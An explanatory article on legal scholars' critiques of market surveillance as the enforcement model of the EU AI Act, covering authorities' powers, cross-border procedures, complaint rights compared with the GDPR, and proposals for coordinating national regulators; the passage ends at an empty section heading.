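# Legal scholars' critiques of market surveillance as the EU AI Act's enforcement model

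## How EU market surveillance works and how the AI Act uses it

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence and entered into force on 1 August 2024. It sorts AI systems by risk. It bans a few practices outright, imposes detailed requirements on "high-risk" systems such as tools for hiring staff or scoring borrowers, requires disclosure in some other cases, and leaves most software alone. The European Commission enforces a separate set of rules for general-purpose AI models, the large models behind chatbots. National market surveillance authorities (MSAs) enforce most other parts of the Act. These public bodies check products already on the market and can demand information, order corrections, withdraw products and impose fines. They usually deal with toys, lifts and electrical goods.

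Legal scholars began to object to this arrangement in 2021, within months of the Commission's first draft. They doubt that bodies with a background in product safety can judge whether software discriminates. They also point out that affected people can do little when an authority fails to act, and that there is no strong mechanism for keeping enforcement consistent across 27 countries. Much of the argument depends on procedural detail.

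### From legal requirement to CE mark

The Act follows the New Legislative Framework (NLF), the EU's common template for product-safety laws. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021), in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, traced much of the draft's wording to the 2008 Decision behind that template. Laws of this type start with broad requirements. Article 15 of the AI Act, for instance, requires high-risk systems to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, but gives no figures. Neighbouring articles set similarly broad requirements for risk management, training data, technical documentation and human oversight.

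European standardisation organisations then fill in the detail by writing harmonised standards at the Commission's request. A provider (the firm that develops a system, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name) gains a presumption of conformity by following these standards, so authorities start by assuming that the system meets the requirements the standards cover. The standards are voluntary, but a provider that doesn't follow them must show compliance another way, which is usually harder. The Commission can also adopt "common specifications" with the same legal effect.

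The next step is the conformity assessment, a check made before sale. Annex III of the Act lists standalone high-risk systems by use, including hiring, education, credit, policing and migration. Providers nearly always assess these systems themselves. A recital in the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the July 2026 regulation that amended the Act, confirms that only the biometric systems on this list can need an outside assessor. That assessor is a notified body, a certification organisation approved by a member state and usually private. According to *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), a research note for the European Parliament, it must be independent of the firms whose systems it assesses.

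AI inside a regulated product, such as a lift or a medical device, follows the assessment procedure in that product's own law. The omnibus states that a high-risk AI component does not by itself require the manufacturer to use a notified body. But where the sector law lets manufacturers skip this outside check if they have applied harmonised standards, they can do so only if they have also applied standards or common specifications covering all the AI requirements.

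The provider then signs a declaration of conformity, affixes the CE mark and can sell throughout the Union. On a hiring tool, the CE mark is the provider's own statement about its product. The first public official to examine the tool closely will normally come from an MSA, after employers have begun to use it. Oversight of these tools therefore depends heavily on surveillance after sale, more so than in sectors where a notified body has already reviewed the file.

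### The authorities and their powers

The Market Surveillance Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020*, sets the minimum powers of every market surveillance authority (MSA). An MSA can require documents, data and access to embedded software. It can inspect premises without warning, open investigations on its own initiative, and buy samples under a cover identity and reverse-engineer them. It can order a firm to correct a fault and, if the firm fails to do so, ban the product from sale or order a recall. It can also impose penalties. Member states may require an MSA to apply to a court before using some of these powers.

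Article 74 of the AI Act extends the whole market surveillance system to AI by broadening two terms in the 2019 regulation, as Drechsler and Vogiatzoglou (2025) explain in *Market surveillance and control of AI systems in the Union market*. A "product" now includes any AI system within the Act's scope, and an "economic operator" now includes deployers, the organisations that use AI systems professionally. Market surveillance therefore covers an employer that uses AI software as well as the firm that sold it.

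The article also gives MSAs powers they don't need for products such as toys. Providers of high-risk systems must give the MSA full access to their documentation and to their training, validation and testing data sets, remotely where appropriate. The MSA can get source code only if it makes a reasoned request, needs the code to assess conformity, and has exhausted testing and auditing based on the provider's data and documents, or found them insufficient.

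These powers are strong on paper, but courts have rarely interpreted them, so no one knows how well they would work against a reluctant software company. Drechsler and Vogiatzoglou found that no question about the 2019 regulation, which has applied since July 2021, had reached the EU's Court of Justice.

Which body holds the powers depends on the system:

- **Ordinary products.** AI in toys, lifts or medical devices goes to the authority that already polices the product, unless the state picks another.
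- **Banks and insurers.** The financial supervisor takes the role where the AI has a "direct connection" with financial services. The recitals suggest that anything a regulated institution uses will qualify, while the article itself reads more narrowly. A bank's hiring software could fall on either side of that line.
- **Law enforcement, migration, courts and elections.** For high-risk systems here, a state must choose its data protection authority or another body that meets the conditions EU law sets for data protection supervisors in policing.
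- **EU institutions.** The European Data Protection Supervisor covers them, except for the Court of Justice acting as a court.

For most other standalone systems, including hiring tools, each state chooses its own authority, and many were late in doing so. Relying on existing bodies saves money, but Drechsler and Vogiatzoglou cite the legal scholar Lilian Edwards's worry that authorities experienced in product safety may take an oversimplified view of how AI systems work. They also doubt that data protection authorities, already struggling with their caseload, can take on the extra work without more staff and money.

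### A hiring tool crosses a border

Suppose the AI Act's high-risk rules already apply, and an employer in Austria ranks job applicants with software sold by a company in Portugal. The company has assessed the software itself and affixed the CE mark. (If it had built the software on its own general-purpose model, the Commission's AI Office would handle the case instead.) Women over fifty begin to notice that they never get an interview.

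The Austrian MSA could hear of this from a rejected applicant, a newspaper or an equality body. The provider might also report it, since providers must report "serious incidents", which include breaches of EU law protecting fundamental rights. Under the EU's 2019 regulation, authorities decide what to check based on risk, weighing factors that include likely hazards, the firm's past record, complaints and press reports. A complaint does not oblige the authority to open a case.

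Austria can act without waiting for Portugal. Under Article 79, whose current wording appears in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the MSA of any member state must evaluate a system once it has "sufficient reason" to consider it a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. The evaluation covers all the Act's requirements, with particular attention to vulnerable groups, and Article 79 sets no deadline for finishing it. Because the suspected harm is discrimination, the Austrian MSA must also inform and cooperate with the national bodies that protect fundamental rights. If it cannot get the information it needs from Portugal, it can ask its Portuguese counterpart, which has 30 days to supply whatever it considers relevant. The counterpart may refuse if the request is poorly substantiated or would substantially impair its own work.

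If the MSA finds that the company never properly examined its training data for bias, it must normally give the company at least 10 working days to respond before issuing an order. The MSA then orders the company to correct, withdraw or recall the tool by a deadline the MSA sets, which cannot exceed 15 working days for a standalone system. That leaves little time to retrain and retest a model, so withdrawal may often be the realistic outcome. The company must apply the correction to every copy it has supplied in the Union. If the MSA thinks the problem extends beyond Austria, it also tells the Commission and the other member states what it found and what it ordered.

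If the company does not respond adequately, the MSA must provisionally restrict or ban the tool on the Austrian market, withdraw it or recall it. It notifies the Commission and the other states of the defect, the risk, the measure and the company's arguments. The Commission and the other authorities then have three months to object. If nobody does, the measure counts as justified, and authorities elsewhere must restrict the tool on their own markets too. Under the 2019 regulation, they must in any case presume a product non-compliant once one MSA has decided that it is, unless an authority has done its own investigation and concluded the opposite.

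Now suppose Portugal's authority has done exactly that and objects. Under Article 81, the Commission consults the Austrian authority and the company, evaluates the Austrian measure and decides whether it was justified. The Commission can also step in without an objection if it considers the measure contrary to EU law. It must decide within six months of Austria's notification, so an objection on the last permitted day leaves it about three months. If the Commission upholds the measure, all member states must restrict the tool; otherwise, Austria must lift the ban. If the company followed a harmonised standard and the standard was at fault, the Commission must also start the procedure for challenging it.

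For practices that the Act bans, the three-month period drops to 30 days and the six-month period to 60 days. In ordinary cases, the hearing, the correction period and the Commission's review take roughly seven months in total if everyone acts promptly, not counting the evaluation, which can take any length of time.

The Act lets companies classify some Annex III systems as not high-risk if they pose no significant risk. If a company has classified its hiring tool this way, Article 80 lets the MSA re-examine the classification, order full compliance, and fine the company if it misclassified the tool to escape the rules. If the tool meets every requirement but still threatens fundamental rights, Article 82 lets the MSA demand further measures from the company, and the Commission reviews what the MSA has done.

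This whole process depends on an authority taking action. If the Austrian MSA examines the tool and decides not to act, it has no measure to notify, and other states and the Commission have nothing to review under Article 81. The applicants have no part in the procedure either, as the right to a hearing belongs to the company.

### The GDPR as a yardstick

Critics tend to compare this procedure with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law of 2016. Under the GDPR, a person who believes an organisation has misused their data can complain to a data protection authority. The authority must investigate as far as appropriate and report back. If it fails to handle the complaint or gives no update for three months, the person can take it to court. They can also sue the organisation directly for compensation. The authority must act with "complete independence" and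 may not take instructions from anyone, a status based on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. MSAs must exercise their powers "independently, impartially and without bias", which is a weaker guarantee. Drechsler and Vogiatzoglou wonder whether even a data protection authority keeps the independence the Charter demands when it acts as an MSA.

Cross-border cases under the GDPR go through a one-stop shop, in which the authority of the company's main EU establishment leads. It sends a draft decision to the other authorities concerned, which have four weeks to object. If the lead authority rejects an objection, the dispute goes to the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings the national authorities together and can issue a binding decision, normally by a two-thirds majority. The AI Act has no such lead authority, and its own board of national representatives only advises and coordinates,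 but the Commission takes a binding decision at EU level under Article 81. The larger difference concerns inaction. Under the GDPR, a lead authority that proposes to clear a company must also send that draft to the other authorities, which can object to it.

### Fines and dates

Member states write their own penalty rules within the Act's ceilings. Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)* lists these ceilings from the consolidated text: €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover for prohibited practices, €15 million or 3% for most other breaches, and €7.5 million or 1% for misleading information. The ceiling is the higher of the two amounts for large companies and the lower for small and medium-sized firms. The omnibus extended the lower amount to somewhat bigger "small mid-caps", except for prohibited practices. The Portuguese company would face the middle tier.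 For comparison, the GDPR's top ceiling is €20 million or 4%.

The procedure in Articles 79 to 81 has applied since 2 August 2026, which Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* gives as the Act's general starting date. An MSA can already use it against prohibited practices, such as inferring employees' emotions at work. The EU has postponed the requirements for standalone high-risk systems in Annex III from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for high-risk AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) names employment among the Annex III areas affected. The EU said that the standards were late and that member states had been slow to set up their authorities, so the NLF model lacked both the detail for providers to follow and the bodies to check them.

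The high-risk rules also exempt systems already on the market before the relevant date, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities are an exception and must comply by 2 August 2030. If the Portuguese company starts selling its tool in November 2027 and doesn't change the design, it can keep selling it to private employers without ever meeting the high-risk requirements.

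## The 2021 critique by Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius, and what the final Act changed

Michael Veale of University College London and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius of Radboud University published their article a few months after the Commission released its draft in April 2021. Most of the article examines the draft's bans, its requirements for high-risk systems, and how far it would stop member states from making stricter rules. In the last part, on enforcement, Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius argue that authorities with a product-safety background would be slow to hear about violations of people's rights, and that nobody outside industry could press those authorities to act.

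### The argument against the draft

Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius pointed out that, under the draft, an MSA would learn of problems mainly from the companies it polices. Users of an AI system (the final Act calls them deployers) had to watch for new risks and malfunctions and tell the provider. The provider had to tell the MSA if its own monitoring revealed a risk or a breach. This may work well enough for lifts, whose failures people notice, but a biased hiring tool can run for years without anyone at either company noticing. A company that does notice has reasons to keep quiet.

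The draft gave people affected by an AI system no right to complain to a market surveillance authority and no right to sue a provider or user for breaking the rules, although Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius thought national courts might take the Act's standards into account in ordinary damages claims. Consumer groups could not complain on anyone's behalf, whereas the GDPR lets non-profits do so. Under the Commission's general guidance on product law, member states must let consumers and other interested parties submit complaints and must follow these up appropriately. The 2019 Market Surveillance Regulation requires only that authorities have a procedure for following up complaints and give complaints some weight when deciding what to check.

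Complaint rights matter to the argument because they can push a hesitant regulator to take on a powerful technology company. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius cite the Schrems case. In 2013 Max Schrems, then an Austrian law student, complained to Ireland's data protection authority about Facebook's transfers of his data to the United States. The authority declined to investigate. Schrems challenged the refusal in an Irish court, which referred the case to the EU's Court of Justice. In 2015 that court struck down Safe Harbor, the arrangement that thousands of companies relied on to send data from the EU to the United States.

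Schrems obtained that ruling, which no regulator had asked for, because he could complain to a data protection authority and go to court when it turned him down. Under the draft AI Act, only those with obligations under the Act could challenge a market surveillance authority's decision. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius concluded that the draft lacked "a bottom-up force to hold regulators to account for weak enforcement". They expected enforcement to be even weaker than under the GDPR, which they already considered poorly enforced.

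Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius also thought the draft applied product regulation too broadly. Only its high-risk rules followed the pattern of the New Legislative Framework. The bans and transparency duties also applied to organisations that merely used AI, and the draft brought these under the market surveillance authorities (MSAs) by adding "user" to the "economic operators" covered by the 2019 regulation. Bodies that inspect goods would thus have to look for undisclosed deepfakes on social networks, judge whether a firm's digital practices were manipulative, and examine how welfare agencies use algorithms. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius doubted that MSAs had the forensic skills to investigate deepfakes, and were unsure whether an MSA could even unmask a professional user who posted them on a platform.

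EU law did not guarantee that market surveillance authorities would be independent of government, which matters most when the system under investigation belongs to a ministry. The Commission expected enforcement of the whole Act to need between 1 and 25 extra full-time posts at member-state level. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius called this "dangerously optimistic" and noted that the larger data protection authorities had hundreds of staff.

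Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius approved of the draft's public database of standalone high-risk systems. It would help market surveillance authorities find illegal systems, and journalists and campaigners could search it too. Their reservation was that an outsider who found something suspicious would have had no formal way to make an authority respond.

Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius saw a better model in the EU Timber Regulation, a law against trade in illegally logged wood. Under it, the authority had to accept "substantiated concerns" from civil society groups and others, and was to "endeavour" to check the firms concerned. This proposal was modest, because the passage they cite is a recital, part of the law's explanatory preamble, and an authority that must endeavour to check can still decide not to. The deforestation law that the EU adopted in 2023 to replace the Timber Regulation goes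 further by letting people who raise such concerns ask a court to review an authority's failure to act, which shows that EU law on goods can accommodate strong complaint rights.

### Early support and the Commission's case

In their June 2021 joint opinion on the draft, the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) called the absence of any reference to affected individuals a "blind spot". The legal scholar Melanie Fink made a similar objection that year. Margot Kaminski, who reviewed the article for Jotwell in October 2021, thought it was too mild because it treated the missing rights mainly as bad regulatory design, while she found the omission shocking in itself. She also wondered whether other EU laws might fill the gap. By 2023 the point was familiar enough that *The E.U.'s Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023), an assessment based on ordoliberal economics, could cite several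 other works in support of it.

The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a human rights organisation, made the most specific demands. In *Flaws in ex-post enforcement in the AI Act* (2022), it asked lawmakers to oblige authorities to act on complaints within set deadlines, to give complainants standing in the procedure, and to let individuals and organisations take operators to court. It also calculated that the Commission's staffing estimate, which was per member state, came to between 27 and 675 posts across the Union. ICCL warned that providers from outside the EU could pick a lax or under-resourced authority by choosing the country in which to appoint their representative.

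The Commission's memorandum, which ICCL quotes, described internal checks before sale, combined with "strong ex-post enforcement", as a reasonable solution for an innovative sector in which auditing expertise was only beginning to accumulate. Relying on existing authorities fits that reasoning, because medical device inspectors already know the devices, the manufacturers and the sector's law, while 27 new agencies would have had to compete for the few people able to audit AI.

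The lawmakers address remedies in the final Act's preamble, where they write that Union and national law "already provide effective remedies" to people whom AI systems harm (European Commission, *Recital 170*). This is a fair reply in some cases, and it partly answers Kaminski's question. A woman rejected by a hiring tool can sue the employer under equality law and complain to a data protection authority about the use of her data. But she must first suspect the tool and then find some evidence of how it works. These remedies are also mainly against the employer, and they give her no obvious way to enforce the AI Act's own rules on, for instance, the software company's training data.

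### A right to complain, but not to an answer

Lawmakers met the most basic demand by creating a right to complain. They partly met the demands for explanations, group action, independence and expertise. They added no right to take an inactive authority or a non-compliant provider to court, and they kept the product regime's wide reach.

Article 85 lets any natural or legal person complain to the relevant market surveillance authority if they have grounds to think someone has infringed the Act. According to the law firm Steptoe's *What are the rights provided by the AI Act?*, the complainant does not appear to need legal standing or a specific interest. In this respect the Act is more generous than the GDPR. An association can complain about a suspicious system in its own name without first finding a victim.

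In 2024 Claudio Novelli and co-authors described the right to complain under the Act as "unclear". That needs correcting, because Article 85 states the right in plain terms. The doubtful part is what a complaint obliges the authority to do, and here the GDPR is much stronger:

| | GDPR complaint | Article 85 complaint |
|---|---|---|
| **Who can complain** | The person whose data is at issue, or a non-profit acting for them | Anyone with grounds to suspect an infringement |
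| **What the authority must do** | Investigate as far as appropriate | Take the complaint into account in its surveillance work and follow its own procedure |
| **Reply to the complainant** | Progress and outcome, with an update within three months | None required by the Act |
| **If the authority does nothing** | The complainant can go to court | No court remedy in the Act |
| **Claim against the company** | Court action, including for compensation | None created by the Act |

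Article 85 requires MSAs to take complaints "into account for the purpose of conducting market surveillance activities". The 2019 regulation already treated complaints in much the same way when Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius wrote, so Article 85 lets anyone complain but adds little to what an MSA must do. If the Austrian authority files away a rejected applicant's letter without acting on it, she cannot use the AI Act to take the regulator to court, as Schrems did. National administrative law may let her challenge the inaction, depending on the country.

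Other provisions of the Act, in the amended text published by Osborne Clarke, treat people and authorities who report problems better than Article 85 does. When the EDPS considers fining an EU institution, it must associate complainants "closely with the proceedings". When a national MSA asks the Commission's AI Office to look into a system under the Office's control, the Office must say within four months whether it will act, and give reasons if it won't. The Office may also act on an individual's complaint, but it doesn't have to give that person such a reply. Article 87 applies the EU's whistleblower directive to breaches of the Act, so an engineer who reports an employer's biased software to an authority should normally receive feedback within three months. Lawmakers could have written a similar duty to respond into Article 85.

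On its page *Market surveillance authorities under AI Act*, the European Commission calls complaints from individuals an "essential contribution" to effective enforcement, but this is hard to reconcile with a right to complain that doesn't guarantee a reply.

The new right at least makes the MSAs less dependent on companies for information. Companies remain an important source, though, and the duty to report serious incidents works poorly for discrimination. A provider must report an incident once it has established a link between its system and the harm, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. ICCL objected to this test in the draft because a provider could avoid reporting by finding another explanation for the harm, especially where its software was one part of a larger system. The final Article 73 keeps the test. In a hiring case, the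 provider would in effect have to conclude that its product had contributed to a breach of equality law.

### Explanations, courts and group actions

Article 86 creates a right that the 2021 draft lacked. Someone subject to a decision based on the output of a high-risk system can ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. *The EU AI Act in Development Practice* (2025) overstates this as a right to an explanation of every individual algorithmic decision. The right covers only systems listed in Annex III, excluding those for critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Other laws can restrict the right, and it applies only where EU law does not already provide an equivalent one.

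An explanation could give a rejected applicant the evidence she needs for a discrimination claim. But she has to know that the employer used such a system, and the explanation comes from the employer, who may not understand much about how the software ranks people. Enforcement is also uncertain, because Article 86 is not on the Act's list of breaches that carry the middle tier of fines. For most deployers, any penalty will therefore depend on national rules. The right has formally applied since August 2026, but the rules that define which Annex III systems are high-risk don't apply until December 2027, so she probably can't make much use of it before then.

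*The EU AI Act in Development Practice* notes that the Act does not guarantee compensation, so anyone who wants it must seek it under other laws. The Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have made some damages claims easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025. The EU's product liability rules cover harms such as death and property damage, but not the loss of a job opportunity to a biased ranking.

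Lawmakers went furthest beyond the draft on collective action. The GDPR lets a non-profit bring a complaint on a person's behalf, which *The European Union general data protection regulation* (2025) counts among that law's tools for more vigorous enforcement. Article 110 of the AI Act instead adds the Act to the laws covered by the 2020 Representative Actions Directive, under which organisations approved by a member state can sue traders that harm the collective interests of consumers. These organisations can ask a court to stop the infringement and can seek redress. The omnibus brought the start date of Article 110 forward by six days, to 27 July 2026.

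This lets a consumer organisation go to court without waiting for an MSA to act, which suits cases such as a manipulative shopping assistant or an unfair credit score. But the directive protects consumers in their dealings with traders, and many of the people the critics worried about are not customers of a business. A benefits claimant deals with a public agency and an asylum seeker with a border authority. A job applicant would struggle to qualify as a consumer of the employer's recruitment software. Redress also depends on remedies under other EU or national law, since the AI Act creates no right to compensation. The action is brought against the company, so it can't force a passive regulator to open a case.

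### Independence, expertise and staff

Article 70 requires independence but does not rule out instructions from government. *Responsible authorities for the enforcement of the AI Act on national level* (2024) cites a recital that lets member states appoint "any kind of public entity", so an office inside a ministry could qualify.

The Act is stricter for police, migration, courts and elections, where the market surveillance authority must be as independent as a data protection authority. Lawmakers thus accepted the critics' point where state power is most obvious, but did not extend it to welfare, one of Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius's examples. A government can still assign oversight of its benefits algorithms to a body without that degree of independence, even though a wrong score may cost a family its income.

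The Act requires an MSA to have enough permanent staff who between them understand AI technologies, data protection, cybersecurity, fundamental rights, and health and safety risks. The draft already included much of this list. Each member state must review the requirements every year, and every two years it must report to the Commission on its authorities' money and staff and whether these are adequate. The Commission passes the reports to the AI Board, which can discuss them and make recommendations.

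Article 70 sets no minimum number of posts, so it does not settle the dispute over the estimate of 1 to 25 staff. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a study of how far EU rules shape AI markets elsewhere, noted that the draft gave authorities sanctioning powers similar to those under the GDPR, but that their capacity to use these powers was much less certain. It also predicted that staff numbers would grow over time, which makes the original estimate a weaker guide to long-run staffing than some critics implied.

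Lawmakers still treat users as economic operators, so market surveillance authorities still have to police conduct that has little to do with selling a product. But lawmakers did improve the authorities' tools. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties had asked for explicit powers to inspect systems remotely, and Article 74 now lets authorities carry out inspections and reverse-engineer samples remotely where appropriate.

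### Fundamental-rights bodies and the public database

Article 77 is meant to compensate for MSAs' lack of fundamental-rights expertise. It gives equality bodies, data protection authorities and similar institutions access to information and documentation created under the Act when they need it for their work. If the documents aren't enough to establish whether someone has violated fundamental rights, such a body can ask the MSA to organise technical testing of a high-risk system. The MSA must do so within a reasonable time and involve the body closely.

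Under the 2024 text, a body could request documents on its own authority and only had to inform the MSA. Under the July 2026 amendment, it must send the request to the MSA, which has to obtain the material from the provider or deployer where necessary and without undue delay. *The AI Omnibus* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi and its partners, argues that this adds friction and weakens independent oversight, especially of police and migration systems.

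The new text has advantages that partly offset this. Access is no longer limited to the systems listed in Annex III, and the MSA now has an explicit duty to cooperate. A recital in the omnibus itself, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), confirms that the bodies keep any power they have under other laws to demand information directly from companies. A data protection authority may lose little because it has strong powers of its own, but an equality body without such powers now depends on the MSA's diligence, which Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius told lawmakers in 2021 not to rely on. In their January 2026 response to the proposal, the EDPB and EDPS supported smoother cooperation but wanted clearer roles for each authority, Mondaq reports.

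Even with good cooperation, someone has to decide whether a system violates a fundamental right. *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* (2025) lists as open questions what role market surveillance authorities will play in identifying such violations and how much weight they will give to deployers' own fundamental rights impact assessments. Neither Article 77 nor the omnibus resolves these questions.

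Article 85 removes the main objection to the public database, since anyone who finds a suspicious entry can now complain about it. But the omnibus has made some entries less informative. Providers that classify an Annex III system as not high-risk must still register it, after lawmakers rejected a Commission proposal to drop the requirement, and must still name the exemption they rely on. They no longer have to summarise their grounds or list the countries where they sell the system. MSAs can ask for the full assessment, but a journalist or campaigner who wants to challenge the classification must do so without the provider's reasoning.

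## Novelli and co-authors on coordination between national authorities, and the record so far

Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius had asked whether market surveillance authorities (MSAs) were the right bodies to protect people's rights. By the spring of 2024, lawmakers had settled on MSAs. In *A Robust Governance for the AI Act*, Novelli, Hacker and colleagues (2024) asked instead whether authorities in 27 countries, with different budgets and governments, would apply the Act in the same way. The team included specialists in law, public administration and digital ethics, and much of their article concerns how to organise, staff and connect the bodies that enforce the Act.

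### Where a state should put its AI experts

Novelli and colleagues compare three ways of organising supervision within a state. A new AI agency could recruit people with exactly the right skills, but it would take a long time to set up and would start without knowledge of particular industries. An existing agency already has an organisation and knows its sector. Bank supervisors, for example, have had considerable experience of testing machine learning models since at least the 2008 financial crisis. But agencies may quarrel over who gets the job, and the one chosen may look at AI too narrowly. The third option is a "competence centre" inside an existing authority, where lawyers, computer scientists and other specialists form teams for particular cases.

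For Germany, Novelli and colleagues preferred the competence centre. The Federal Office for Information Security understands technical risks but doesn't cover every regulatory question. The Federal Network Agency regulates infrastructure and online platforms but could lack AI expertise, while the data protection authorities of the German states might not deal fully with harms beyond privacy. A competence centre attached to the network agency or to BaFin, the financial supervisor, could draw on that regulator's experience and bring in the missing skills. They conceded that technical staff would be hard to recruit, and expected politicians to find it easier to hand the work to an existing agency.

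Germany has since moved in roughly the direction they recommended. The federal cabinet adopted a bill in February 2026 that gives the Federal Network Agency the main role, according to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that tracks how states implement the Act. Pinto (2025) reports in *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* that an earlier draft also set up a new body within the agency. In June 2026 the bill still had to pass both chambers of parliament.

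Expertise was only one reason for the decision to pass over Germany's data protection authorities, which called it a "massive weakening of fundamental rights". According to their statement, which Pinto quotes, the draft justified the decision partly by the need to remove barriers to innovation, since data protection authorities "focus primarily on the protection of fundamental rights". Germany could therefore end up with the kind of organisation Novelli and colleagues wanted and still face the 2021 objection that the supervisor has the wrong priorities.

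The choice of body may also affect consistency between countries. Drawing on public administration research, Novelli and colleagues argue that national agencies separate from ministries tend to build working relationships with their EU-level counterparts, which leads to more uniform practice. In Hungary, by contrast, the Future of Life Institute lists the Minister for Enterprise Development as the market surveillance authority, under a 2025 government decree.

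### A board that can only advise

The AI Board consists of one representative from each member state. The AI Office and the European Data Protection Supervisor attend without a vote. The Board issues recommendations, tries to align administrative practice, and has a standing subgroup in which market surveillance authorities exchange information. It cannot revise a national authority's decision or issue a binding ruling on a dispute between authorities. Novelli and colleagues consider this a serious weakness. They contrast the Board with the European Data Protection Board, which has used its binding powers against what they regard as idiosyncratic decisions by the Irish data protection authority.

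Novelli and colleagues worry most about biometric surveillance. The Act bans police from using real-time facial recognition and similar tools in public spaces, with exceptions for purposes such as finding missing people or preventing a terrorist attack. A government that read these exceptions broadly could identify people at a demonstration. They fear that, in countries with significant democratic backsliding, AI could help stifle legitimate protest and establish "an illiberal surveillance regime".

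Besides the Board, the Commission could also act as a check, because Article 81 lets it rule on contested national measures. In *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU*, the law firm CMS says it hopes this will resolve most consistency problems. This review should work reasonably well against an authority that is too strict, but not against one that is too lenient, because inaction leaves the Commission no measure to review.

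Two other mechanisms can partly make up for this. The first is action by another country's authority. If a Portuguese hiring tool is also on sale in Austria, the Austrian MSA can act alone when the Portuguese authority does nothing, and an uncontested ban extends to the other states. One active authority may therefore be enough for commercial software sold across borders.

The other is an infringement procedure, in which the Commission accuses a state of failing to apply EU law. Pinto explains that it starts with a letter of formal notice and can end at the EU's Court of Justice. The Commission warns that it may use this procedure against states that fail to designate an MSA. Such a failure is easy to prove, because the Commission only has to show that no authority has been designated. It would be much harder to show that an MSA broke EU law by declining to investigate a particular system,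 since the Act gives MSAs considerable discretion. The Commission also decides whether to bring a case, and these cases often take years.

Neither mechanism helps much with the surveillance that worries Novelli and colleagues. If police misuse facial recognition in their own country, the breach lies in how they use it, and an MSA in another country has no authority over them. The Act normally requires a court or an independent administrative authority to approve each use in advance, and the police must notify both the MSA and the data protection authority. The MSA for police systems must also be as independent as a data protection authority, which seems to rule out giving the role to a minister. But all these bodies belong to the same state. If its government has already weakened the courts and regulators, the safeguards could all fail, leaving the slow infringement procedure as the main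 remedy at EU level.

A Board with binding powers could help, depending on how lawmakers designed those powers. If it could revise only decisions that national authorities had notified, it would miss decisions not to act, as Article 81 does. To cover these, authorities would have to report them too, or the Board would need the power to open a case itself. Even then, the Board's members would represent governments and might hesitate to condemn another state's police.

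### Unequal resources

Novelli and colleagues also expect some states to fund their MSAs much better than others, which would make enforcement uneven. They emphasise the harm to start-ups, because slow investigations could delay new products. This seems partly mistaken, because providers can usually start selling without waiting for an MSA. A slow authority is more likely to leave unlawful products on the market, which benefits companies that break the rules. Delay could matter more to companies that want to test a high-risk system in real conditions before launch, since they generally need an MSA to approve the test plan.

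Little evidence shows how large these differences are. Member states had to send the Commission their first reports on the authorities' money and staff by 2 August 2025. That was also the deadline for designating the authorities, so many states did not yet have a complete set to report on. The next reports are not due until August 2027. Surveys of the designations count the authorities but not their staff.

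Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, puts the Commission's evaluation unit at 36 people. That unit deals with the most advanced general-purpose models, so the figure does not show whether an MSA could audit a recruitment or benefits system.

### Conformity shopping

Novelli and colleagues also raise concerns about the notified bodies that carry out outside assessments. They cite research that finds these bodies opaque, partly because they often outsource their work, and that questions their neutrality because they have financial relationships with the companies they assess. The Act requires the national authorities that approve notified bodies to avoid conflicts of interest, but gives little detail on how. If standards differ between countries, a company that fails an assessment in one may apply in another. Novelli and colleagues call this "conformity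 shopping" and compare it to healthcare, where makers of drugs and devices may seek approval in one region after being turned down in another.

The problem is limited for standalone high-risk systems, because only biometric ones can need a notified body, and a provider that has fully applied the relevant harmonised standards can usually avoid using one. If the system is for police, immigration or asylum authorities, a market surveillance authority acts as the notified body, so the provider can't choose a lenient private assessor.

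Conformity shopping is a more realistic danger for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, where outside assessment is common and a certificate from one country allows sale throughout the EU.

### Five proposals

Novelli and colleagues make five proposals:

1. Turn the AI Office into a separate EU agency with its own legal identity and the power to issue binding decisions, like the European Medicines Agency.
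2. Merge the Advisory Forum, which represents industry, civil society and academia, with the Scientific Panel of independent experts.
3. Improve coordination among EU bodies whose work touches on AI, either through the existing network of EU agencies or through a new AI Coordination Hub.
4. Create a mechanism within the AI Board for correcting divergent national decisions.
5. Set up a unit, for example in the AI Office, to identify the best and worst practices and help authorities learn from them.

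The case for an independent agency is that it would be less exposed to the Commission's political priorities. Novelli and colleagues acknowledge that it could become isolated, or limit its own workload by declaring that only "pure AI" falls within its remit. They illustrate the need for coordination with the Italian data protection authority's decision to suspend ChatGPT, which no other EU data protection authority copied.

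Most of these proposals would reorganise bodies at EU level and affect national MSAs only indirectly. Correcting national decisions through the Board would improve consistency the most, but it would also take the most power from member states, and lawmakers have not adopted it. The AI Office remains part of the Commission, though the July 2026 amendment gave it more to supervise. The Forum and the Panel are still separate. When the Forum met in November 2026, the Panel had its own chair and vice-chair (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

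### Why there are so many authorities

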